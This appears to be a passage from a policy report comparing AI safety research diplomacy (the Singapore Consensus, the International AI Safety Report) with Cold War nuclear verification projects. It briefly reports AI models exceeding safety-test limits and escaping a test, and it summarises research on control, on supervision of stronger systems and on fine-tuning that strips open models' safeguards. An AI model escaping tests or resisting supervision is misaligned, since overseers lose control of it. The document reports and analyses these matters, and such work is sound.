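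But a government learns little from an open letter about what its rival's experts would accept. People who agree with the finished text sign it, and those who disagree don't. A negotiated statement is more informative because the participants had to find words that both groups could sign, as they did on open-weight models in London. A list of 34 countries shows how widely the idea appeals, but not whether anyone who advises a Chinese ministry supports it.

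Open letters also compete with one another. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported that more than 1,250 AI researchers and executives signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, which warned that the world lacked the means to slow AI development deliberately. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for stronger cyber defences but did not commit a specific sum of money. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, published another letter in 2025 against developing superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the 2023 letter had not changed the industry's pace.

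Bengio has signed several such letters, but he sees their limits. In September he pointed out that when one side argues more loudly, its opponents can do the same, according to Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. He wanted a global discussion that examined the evidence and acknowledged uncertainty.

The October letter soon ran into this difficulty. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) presented the letter's demands alongside the view of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who had said days earlier that its AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. LeCun did not sign the letter. An undecided reader could reasonably have remained undecided.

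Governments can also make joint statements, but rival governments may not sign them. On 21 September 2026, more than twenty leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore, called for mandatory testing and suggested an international body to set standards and verify compliance. The body resembles what the scientists had proposed in Venice and Shanghai, but neither the United States nor China signed the statement. Chinese and American participants in the dialogues have been signing such proposals since 2024, although none of them could commit their governments.

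A convener could use the October letter as a draft for a negotiated text. Chinese participants would probably want to know who could read the incident register, and whether Washington might use a Chinese company's report as grounds for sanctions. American companies would have similar worries about Beijing. An open letter can leave such questions for later, but a register without Chinese reports would have missed at least one of the summer's incidents, in which a model from Moonshot went beyond the limits of a safety test.

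## Agreeing on research priorities

Unlike an international register of AI incidents, a list of research problems doesn't need an organization to run it or companies willing to trust that organization with their failures. Scientists also don't have to settle which companies should pay to reduce a danger before agreeing that nobody knows how to measure it.

China and the United States did not join the September 2026 declaration on controlling frontier AI, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported. By then, scientists from both countries had helped write two editions of a shared research agenda, the Singapore Consensus.

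People with different concerns can agree on a research agenda by each adding topics, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, whereas a rule would force them to choose between positions. They can also add the questions they disagree on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts think loss of control within the next several years is implausible and others think it is likely. It concludes that researchers need better ways to assess the risk, which both groups can accept.

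Rivals can also share some safety knowledge at little risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, with the Soviet Union. The Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

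Singapore's government has adopted this reasoning. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries could start with scientific cooperation, such as comparable testing methods, even while they disagree about how to govern AI (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Three days earlier, another minister, Tan Kiat How, had argued that countries need common ground on evaluation and incident reporting but not identical regulation (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

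Because agreement of this kind costs so little, it is weak evidence that anyone will act on it.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, representatives of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind the meeting, describe its aim as a practical, shared research agenda.

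A committee of eight had already written a draft. They were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and three computer scientists from Berkeley, Montreal and Singapore. They drew on the first International AI Safety Report and thirteen research agendas and surveys, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text several times before it came out on 8 May.

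Nobody signed the resulting document, which lists its contributors and their institutions but does not break them down by country. The contributors took part as individuals. About fifteen worked at Chinese institutions, half of them at Tsinghua. None worked for a Chinese AI company, whereas Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all had employees on the list. The list also includes British, Japanese, Korean and French government institutes, but not the American one.

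Euronews (2025) quoted Xue calling the document "a promising sign" in an era of geopolitical fragmentation. Tegmark said the companies sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns. However, everyone on the list had accepted an invitation to an AI safety conference, so this was a consensus among people who already thought the subject important.

Tegmark and colleagues divide the research into three areas and leave out AI policy altogether.

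**Assessing risk.** Outside auditors need to test a model thoroughly, but the developer may fear that they will steal it, and the auditors may fear that a developer who sees the tests will train the model to pass them. Tegmark and colleagues want a testing system that hides the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the auditors and the tests from the developer. They think this is possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each test requires and build efficient software. Such a system would be most useful to rivals, because a Chinese laboratory could test an American model without either side having to trust the other much.

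**Building trustworthy systems.** A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data are often enough to undo an open model's safeguards. Suggested remedies include changing the initial training data and teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. Many open models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese researchers have at least as much reason as Americans to work on this problem.

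**Controlling systems after deployment.** People may not be able to check the work of a system that is more capable than they are. One proposal is to have a weaker but trusted system supervise the stronger one. Another is to have two strong systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Both may fail for systems far beyond human ability, so the research problem is to estimate how often a chain of such supervisors would fail, which a group at MIT has begun to do.

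The text hardly ranks anything, which is a practical weakness. Tegmark and colleagues identify "frontiers for future work" under almost every heading, so a funder with money for three projects would find dozens of candidates and little help in choosing.

### The 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out in July.

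Casper and Mindermann do more to rank the problems, giving priority to the growing misuse of AI, the safety of open models, and AI systems that resist or detect human supervision. They estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A separate note sorts the research by seven policy concerns, such as biological weapons, child safety and mental health, and lists the most urgent work on each.

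The edition also has a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and attacks that are not prevented, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software faster. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The report also compares rules and guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Policy research is still formally out of scope, but these recommended practices are much closer to rules than anything in the first edition.

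The science of measuring AI risk and the assessment of dangerous capabilities no longer have their own headings. Work on benchmarks and audits now comes under "System Evaluations". The plainer heading "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" replaces "AGI and ASI control problem" (the initials stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence).

The tone on loss of control has also changed. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues reported a broad consensus that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it. A year later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that abilities and behaviour that undermine human control had become an early warning and a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

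Chinese participation grew most in the leadership. Five of the 14 steering committee members are from Chinese institutions, up from two of eight in 2025. All eight earlier members remain, and the new members from Chinese institutions are Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse. Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, also supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

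More than twenty people from Chinese institutions appear in the new edition, including staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT. None are from DeepSeek or Moonshot, which make some of the best-known Chinese open models.

Most of the large American companies on the 2025 list returned in 2026, but xAI did not. Several independent American research groups are also missing, including RAND and METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Zeng Yi and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are absent too. The list does not show whether those missing declined, were busy or were never invited. The American government's institute is absent again, so CAICT, a think tank answerable to a Chinese ministry, took part without an American counterpart.

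### The International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus sets out what scientists should research, while the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarizes what they already know. The report's authority comes from governments, which asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time to inform talks at a summit in India, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

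More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an expert panel, which gave technical comments on a draft of the report. Bengio and colleagues, a writing team of more than 30 people, had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations and caution that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can therefore support the report without accepting every finding, but it cannot easily have an awkward one removed.

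China nominated a member of the panel, and Yao and Zhang were among the 24 senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only writer listed with a Chinese institution, and no Chinese company is listed among the industry reviewers.

China had an official place but little part in the writing, and the American position was almost the reverse. The United States took part in the 2024 interim report but is not listed among the countries that nominated panel members in 2026. Yet many of the writers work at American universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Chinese officials could therefore dismiss the findings as Western, and American officials could point out that their government had not endorsed them.

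### What rivals could safely study together

Scientists who agree that a problem matters may still be unable to work on it together, because the work could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, the organiser of the International Dialogues, look at this obstacle. They ask four questions about any joint project:

- Would it make the most capable AI systems more powerful everywhere?
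- Would it help the rival's AI more than one's own?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid or computer networks?
- Would it give the partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas and judge verification and shared protocols to be easier than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. A method for checking that figure does not make any model more capable, and it need not tell a rival anything beyond the claim itself. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

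Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. Inspectors may see a data centre's security systems, and engineers may need to know a great deal about a chip to design a checking device for it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The techniques used in **evaluations** can make systems more capable, although evaluations do not do so directly. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once a way to do this, and it improved results on many tasks. A laboratory that shares its testing methods may therefore also be sharing ways to build a stronger system. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target to work towards.

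Testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks can reveal what a country knows about attack and defence, and joint testing may require access to the partner's models. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk, as does research on why evaluations go wrong, for instance because a model saw the questions during training.

The easier areas also have limits. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are safe to write together largely because they record what both sides already know, so neither side learns much. Verification research would be most useful once the two countries had commitments to verify, and they have made few on AI so far. Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of cooperation by risk and did not try to measure the benefits, so their ranking does not show where joint work would do the most good.

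Tegmark and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues' paper in their list of possible areas of mutual interest. The list includes certain risk evaluations, which belong to an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to cooperate on. But Tegmark and colleagues also see limits on what countries can share. A country might gain by warning others that a new system could help criminals, but the methods for drawing out that ability could be too sensitive to share.

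### Whether joint research followed

American and Chinese scientists were already writing papers together before anyone agreed on priorities. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although Americans write most of their papers on the subject without foreign co-authors. These figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they end well before the first Singapore meeting and cannot show whether the Consensus changed anything.

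The earlier collaboration also shows why governments hesitate. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a way of training much larger models that helped the whole field advance. The work was a great scientific success, but it failed Bucknall and colleagues' test that cooperation should not make AI more powerful everywhere.

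The Consensus and the International AI Safety Report are joint work, but they review other people's research. None of the 22 authors on Bucknall and colleagues' paper lists a Chinese institution, so that paper is not even joint work.

Shared evaluations have mostly involved friendly governments. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. A network of government institutes that doesn't include China ran a pilot test with British and Singaporean software. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has the same title as the report, also describes a test with South Korea of whether AI agents leak private data, and an exercise on the same risk for participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. The closest equivalent between China and the West may be Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of the British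 software, which doesn't require the two sides to run a test together.

These dialogues are weakest on funding. In its *International Scientific Exchange* (2026), IMDA argued for the second meeting partly by saying that cooperation makes better use of limited resources, but the contributors attended as individuals and could not commit anyone's budget. Government funding for joint American and Chinese work is also hard to arrange. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, which would need a lot of public money. They also note that ITER, a fusion project in which rival powers share the costs, is nine years behind schedule.

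More research would not have solved every problem. The 2025 edition named containing risky systems as a growing challenge more than a year before OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Those incentives can come from rules but not from a research agenda.

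Incident reporting, which both editions treat as an area of mutual interest, may be the first topic to be tried in practice. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and then work out how to exchange the information securely. Wong made the same comparison with aviation safety as the Consensus, but The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* does not connect his proposal with it. He addressed the proposal to "like-minded" parties and countries. Unless the United States counts itself among them, the pilot will lack official reports from the country whose companies had the summer's best-known incidents.

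## Measuring together: the seismic stations of 1986–1988

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on what to study about AI but have rarely run experiments together. Soviet and American scientists did so in the 1980s on nuclear testing, a more secret subject. In July 1986, a team from both countries began operating seismometers, which record ground movement, near the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A private American group had arranged the project against the wishes of powerful officials in Washington and Moscow.

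### How the agreement came about

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified the treaty, but both countries said they were keeping to the limit. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the Americans to do the same. Reagan declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban.

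Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group known mainly for suing the government. While trying to count secret American tests, he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada test site could detect the small ones. No donor would pay to monitor only the United States, so he decided to propose stations in both countries. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986. He gave up on the letters after a Soviet diplomat insisted that he also ask Reagan to join the testing moratorium.

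Unofficial contacts worked better. Cochran explained his idea to visiting Soviet scholars at a meeting of the Federation of American Scientists. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel then went to Moscow and persuaded Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president and an adviser to Gorbachev, to hold a workshop on verification. Cochran presented the plan there on 22 May 1986. Six days later Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement to set up three jointly staffed stations around each country's test site.

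Cochran has given two accounts of whether Velikhov had permission. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) says that the Soviet government had approved the basic idea by the day of the signing. In 2026 Cochran said that Velikhov had acted without all the permissions he needed and never got them. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the agreement late, in its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, the day the team set up its first station. The resolution also put Velikhov in charge and ordered an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from a station. As with Pugwash, the Party expected publicity in return for its support.

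### People and money

NRDC had about a month to begin. It raised roughly $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence for the equipment in just over a week. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

Cochran knew little seismology, so he recruited Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado, who assembled a team led by Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and James Brune of the University of Nevada. The Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow supplied the Soviet team. By the end of August the two teams had stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They began with portable instruments and in 1987 installed better ones in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there is less surface noise.

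Not all the seismologists shared NRDC's politics. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of them said he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the team could still do valuable experiments. The Party's orders to its propaganda department suggest he was right about the motives.

### Objections in both capitals

The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, according to *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018). When the Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, they learned they could not yet go to Kazakhstan. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and the team received permission to travel.

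The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. A few days before each test, a military officer flew to every station and sealed the instruments. Getting the team back to restart them took so long that in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. Soviet censors also cut articles about the alleged Soviet treaty violations out of Western journals in the country's libraries, even those arguing that there had been none.

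Cochran and DeWind had briefed the State Department before the Moscow workshop. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, sent a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the project, which Cochran and DeWind took as permission. Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle publicly criticised the project.

The administration then used visas to obstruct the project. Soviet seismologists could visit the planned station sites outside the Nevada test site only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the method the administration wanted both countries to use for measuring tests. The Soviet government refused. The Soviet visitors had seven days in the country and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that officials also justified keeping the visitors away on the grounds that they did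 not represent their government. The Nevada stations began full operation only in early 1988, after the two sides resolved the visa dispute.

### From magnitude to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the largest movement in the first few seconds, adjust it for the wave's period and the distance it has travelled, and express the result on a logarithmic scale called body-wave magnitude, or mb. They convert magnitude into yield with this formula:

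mb = a + b log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists estimate from explosions of known size. The constant a depends heavily on the rock. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave. The mantle under Kazakhstan is cooler, so a bomb of the same size produces a larger signal at distant stations.

The US government's constants were secret, but seismologists have published their own. Common values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main testing area at Semipalatinsk. Suppose distant stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.08.

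- With the Nevada constants, log10(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.667, so the yield is about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.
- With the Semipalatinsk constants, log10(Y) = (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.173, so the yield is about 149 kilotons, just under the limit.

Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan would therefore accuse the Soviet Union of a gross violation when it had kept its promise.

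American seismologists had known about this problem since the 1960s. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) cites a 1965 American test in Alaska that had a yield of 80 kilotons but was 300 kilotons according to the Nevada formula. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force on monitoring agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but increased the risk of seeing one where there was none. The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 until 1990.

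The estimates also had random errors. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test has only about a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and is equally likely to measure 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on the error being in its favour.

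### What the instruments recorded

The Soviet military switched the stations off during its own tests, but they could still help to settle the dispute by recording American ones. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does travelling the other way. The US government knew the yields of its own explosions, so recordings made in Kazakhstan showed how much the waves weakened on the way. Seismologists could then correct for that loss when they measured Soviet tests from Nevada. In April 1987 Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

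In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tonnes in Kazakhstan, one of them on the test site itself. They knew the time, place and size of each explosion, so they could check how well the stations performed. All three stations recorded the explosions clearly. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres away could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, less than one ten-thousandth of the treaty limit. They also report that Soviet seismologists could locate explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres.

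The recordings also confirmed that waves from Semipalatinsk were more than twice as large as those from equal explosions in Nevada. This fits the constants in the example, which differ by 0.4 magnitude units at 150 kilotons, or a factor of two and a half in wave size. After accounting for this difference, and after both governments measured nuclear explosions at the two sites in 1988, Soviet and American specialists concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had exceeded 150 kilotons.

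The chemical explosions were a favourable case, though, because the scientists knew where to listen. A country that wanted to cheat could set off its bomb in a remote place, inside a large cavity that muffled the seismic waves. Theorists had predicted that a cavity would weaken the waves by a factor of about 200. In a 1966 American experiment in Mississippi, the factor was about 60, and smaller at high frequencies, which is why the project used high-frequency instruments. Archambeau and two colleagues estimated that 25 such stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside could detect muffled tests of around one kiloton, but three stations around a known test site could not prove this.

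Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that seismologists in both countries already knew most of the results, including the difference between the rocks. The two researchers conclude that the main achievement was showing the public and politicians what seismology could do. Pilipenko works at the institute that was the Soviet partner, so he has little reason to understate its scientific results.

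### The Joint Verification Experiment and the treaty

Meanwhile, the governments pursued CORRTEX, the method that the Reagan administration preferred. It uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presents the official reason for choosing CORRTEX, which was that distant seismometers were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. But CORRTEX can measure only a test that the host country has announced, so it cannot detect a secret one.

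In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion on the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to press reports at the time, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. These results made it hard to dismiss seismology as the less reliable method, though they do not show that it was better, because both were within CORRTEX's stated error of 30 per cent.

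A new protocol to the treaty, signed in June 1990, allowed on-site measurement, inspections and seismic stations inside the testing country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the 1988 experiments with making ratification possible on 11 December 1990. By then the protocol was of little practical use for monitoring the Soviet Union, which had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier.

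### A warhead on a cruiser

On a flight from Nevada to Washington, Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do next. The superpowers were arguing over whether anyone could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. A Soviet scientist had told Velikhov that he had an instrument that could detect a warhead from a mile away, but American and Soviet physicists had jointly calculated that this was impossible, so Cochran suggested an experiment.

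On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let them test detectors near Yalta on the cruiser *Slava*, which carried a single nuclear-armed missile. The ship was later renamed *Moskva* and has since sunk in the Black Sea (Meduza, *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space*, 2026). The American detector measured gamma rays on the launch tube and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main materials of nuclear weapons, without revealing details of the warhead's design. It would probably have worked from up to four metres away. A Soviet helicopter flying past also detected neutrons from the warhead.

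The launcher stood above deck without shielding, which made the test easy. Cochran says he knew beforehand that detectors could not verify a limit on such missiles, and the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons left the missiles to political declarations without inspections. The experiment mattered because a government had let foreign scientists take sensitive measurements beside one of its warheads.

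### What the private project caused

The project did not cause the Soviet moratorium, which began ten months before the agreement, or Gorbachev's offer to accept verification. Soviet willingness to host foreign seismometers was even older. Khrushchev had offered sealed stations in 1962, and in 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States then withdrew the equipment because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan had also invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the Moscow workshop.

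The private project deserves more credit for the stations that followed. After it showed that Moscow would admit foreign seismologists, IRIS, an American university consortium, negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. By 1993, IRIS had eleven stations operating in the former Soviet Union. Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for NRDC, so both had a stake in this history, but the order of events supports their account. Congress later made the US Air Force responsible for funding NRDC's own stations.

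The effect on American policy was smaller. NRDC believed the project led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. But the House had already called for test ban talks that February, and its negotiators dropped the funding ban before it became law. The administration was still accusing Moscow of likely violations in June 1988, nearly two years after the first station opened. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, under President George H. W. Bush, after official experiments with CORRTEX, which NRDC had regarded as a distraction from a complete ban.

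Even so, the project probably made the official experiments easier for Moscow to accept. American scientists had already worked near Semipalatinsk for two years without a scandal, and Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in the 1988 experiment, had attended Velikhov's workshop. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), three of the participants, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, attribute major policy changes to long struggles by coalitions, with scientists as important contributors.

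### The conditions that made it possible

Gorbachev wanted to prove that he had stopped testing, and Velikhov had enough influence to let foreigners help him do it. Foundations paid quickly, and the American government obstructed the project without forbidding it. It also helped that waves from an explosion travel through rock for thousands of kilometres, so scientists could measure a test without entering the site or learning how the bomb worked. The treaty had also set a limit they could check the result against.

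The existing AI dialogues show that private donors and well-connected scientists are available. But no treaty limits how powerful a model may be, and training one produces no signal like a seismic wave. Satellites can observe a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, but cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. It is unclear whether engineers could design a meter that verifies a promise about AI without exposing the model, or whether Washington or Beijing would let the other's scientists install it. In 1986 Moscow had already stopped nuclear testing and wanted to prove it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet made a comparable commitment on AI that it would benefit from proving it had kept.

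## Cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories

The heads of the Russian and American nuclear weapons laboratories began to visit each other in February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up and less than six years after the first joint seismic station opened. The directors from Sarov and Snezhinsk went to Livermore and Los Alamos, and two weeks later the American directors, including Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos, flew to Russia. Hecker (2017) remembers stepping off an Aeroflot plane to find Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, waiting in the cold to welcome him.

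The American and Russian laboratories worked together for more than twenty years. A similar exchange with China, which Hecker also helped to set up, lasted about four years. Most of the published detail on the Russian work comes from *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a book Hecker edited in which participants from both countries describe what they did. They are proud of the work, so government audit reports are a useful check on their accounts.

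### Why the directors moved first

Some of the scientists had already met. American weapons scientists visited the closed Soviet cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk in 1990 and 1991. *Science Collaboration*, part of an archive at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, traces these visits to a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory.

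President George H. W. Bush's energy secretary, James Watkins, approved the directors' visits. He was worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, and had asked the American directors what to do. Hecker suggested asking the Russians. Viktor Mikhailov, who became minister of atomic energy in 1992, sponsored the visits in Moscow.

Permission for particular projects was harder to get. CNS's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a chapter of the book, describes the process at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. David Nokes, who ran Sandia's Russian projects, says that everything had to pass through several agencies, where many people still saw Russia as the enemy. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos suggested talks on dismantling warheads. The Americans reported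 this to Washington, and in early 1993, still without an answer, Sandia started its own programme on weapon safety and security. Nokes recalls that nobody in Washington was willing to forbid it and a few officials were willing to approve it. The State Department agreed to joint seminars.

The laboratories could also pay for the work themselves, because directors controlled part of their own budgets. Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia, took $1 million from its weapons programme and spent at least 80 per cent of it in Russia. By the end of September 1993, Sandia's programme had 40 projects worth $500,000 in total, and the Americans had met several hundred Russian specialists. Directors needed only a subject that both sides could discuss openly, while diplomats needed an agreement covering secrecy, money and law for the whole relationship, which they first formally discussed in August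 1993.

The directors still had to consider politics at home. Sandia's director turned down the first trip because many members of Congress already resented the laboratories. The next year Hagengruber sent one man to Moscow, joking that a senior delegation would follow if the Russians let him come home.

### Magnetic fields, warheads and plutonium

The joint work began with basic physics, in particular the production of very strong magnetic fields. Scientists create a field inside a metal tube and then crush the tube with explosives so quickly that the field has little time to escape. The field is squeezed into a smaller area and becomes stronger:

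B₂ = B₁ × (r₁ ÷ r₂)²

B₁ and r₁ are the field strength and the tube's radius at the start, and B₂ and r₂ are the same quantities at the end. If the field starts at 16 tesla and the tube shrinks to an eighth of its radius, the field becomes 64 times stronger, or about 1,000 tesla. That is several hundred times the field in a hospital scanner, though it lasts only millionths of a second. Andrei Sakharov had proposed the method in the early 1950s, and Los Alamos had developed its own version. The two laboratories ran their first joint experiment at Sarov in September 1993 and another at Los Alamos later that year.

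Researchers had published on the subject and met at conferences for decades. During one conference in New Mexico in the 1980s, Los Alamos gave a tour of a test site in a high-security canyon. In CNS's *Dennis Erickson Interview*, one of the hosts recalls that the Energy Department told them not to treat its permission for the tour as a precedent, but it became one.

The physics was not entirely separate from weapons, however. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Mikhailov's ministry, says joint work on magnetic generators and computing gave no practical solutions for warheads but did help the Russian scientists who looked after them. The Americans presumably benefited in the same way, and an opponent of the programme could reasonably have objected to this help.

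The laboratories next turned to warhead safety. According to Rady Ilkaev of the Sarov laboratory, the Chernobyl accident had convinced most Russian weapons specialists that they needed technical safeguards as well as rules for staff, and the Americans had better ones. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg. They planned workshops on assessing risks and on moving weapons safely, and thought a glossary would be useful. The laboratories were also developing a container for the plutonium cores of warheads that would survive a crash or a fire. To design it, the Americans needed to know the size of the Russian cores and how much heat they gave off. These were delicate questions, and Ilkaev decided which ones the project required and dismissed the rest.

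The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security exchanges in December 1994, about two years after their laboratories had begun such work.

Protecting nuclear material cost far more than either. The aim was to stop theft, with fences, cameras and sensors, and to detect it, with accurate records of how much plutonium and uranium each site held. American laboratories signed contracts directly with the Russian sites, as GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* describes. GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed the work repeatedly:

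- In 2001 the Energy Department was improving security for 192 tonnes of weapons-usable material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). Russian secrecy was holding up work on several hundred tonnes more.
- By 2003 the departments of Energy and Defense had committed more than $1.8 billion since 1992 to protecting Russian weapons and materials, as GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reported.
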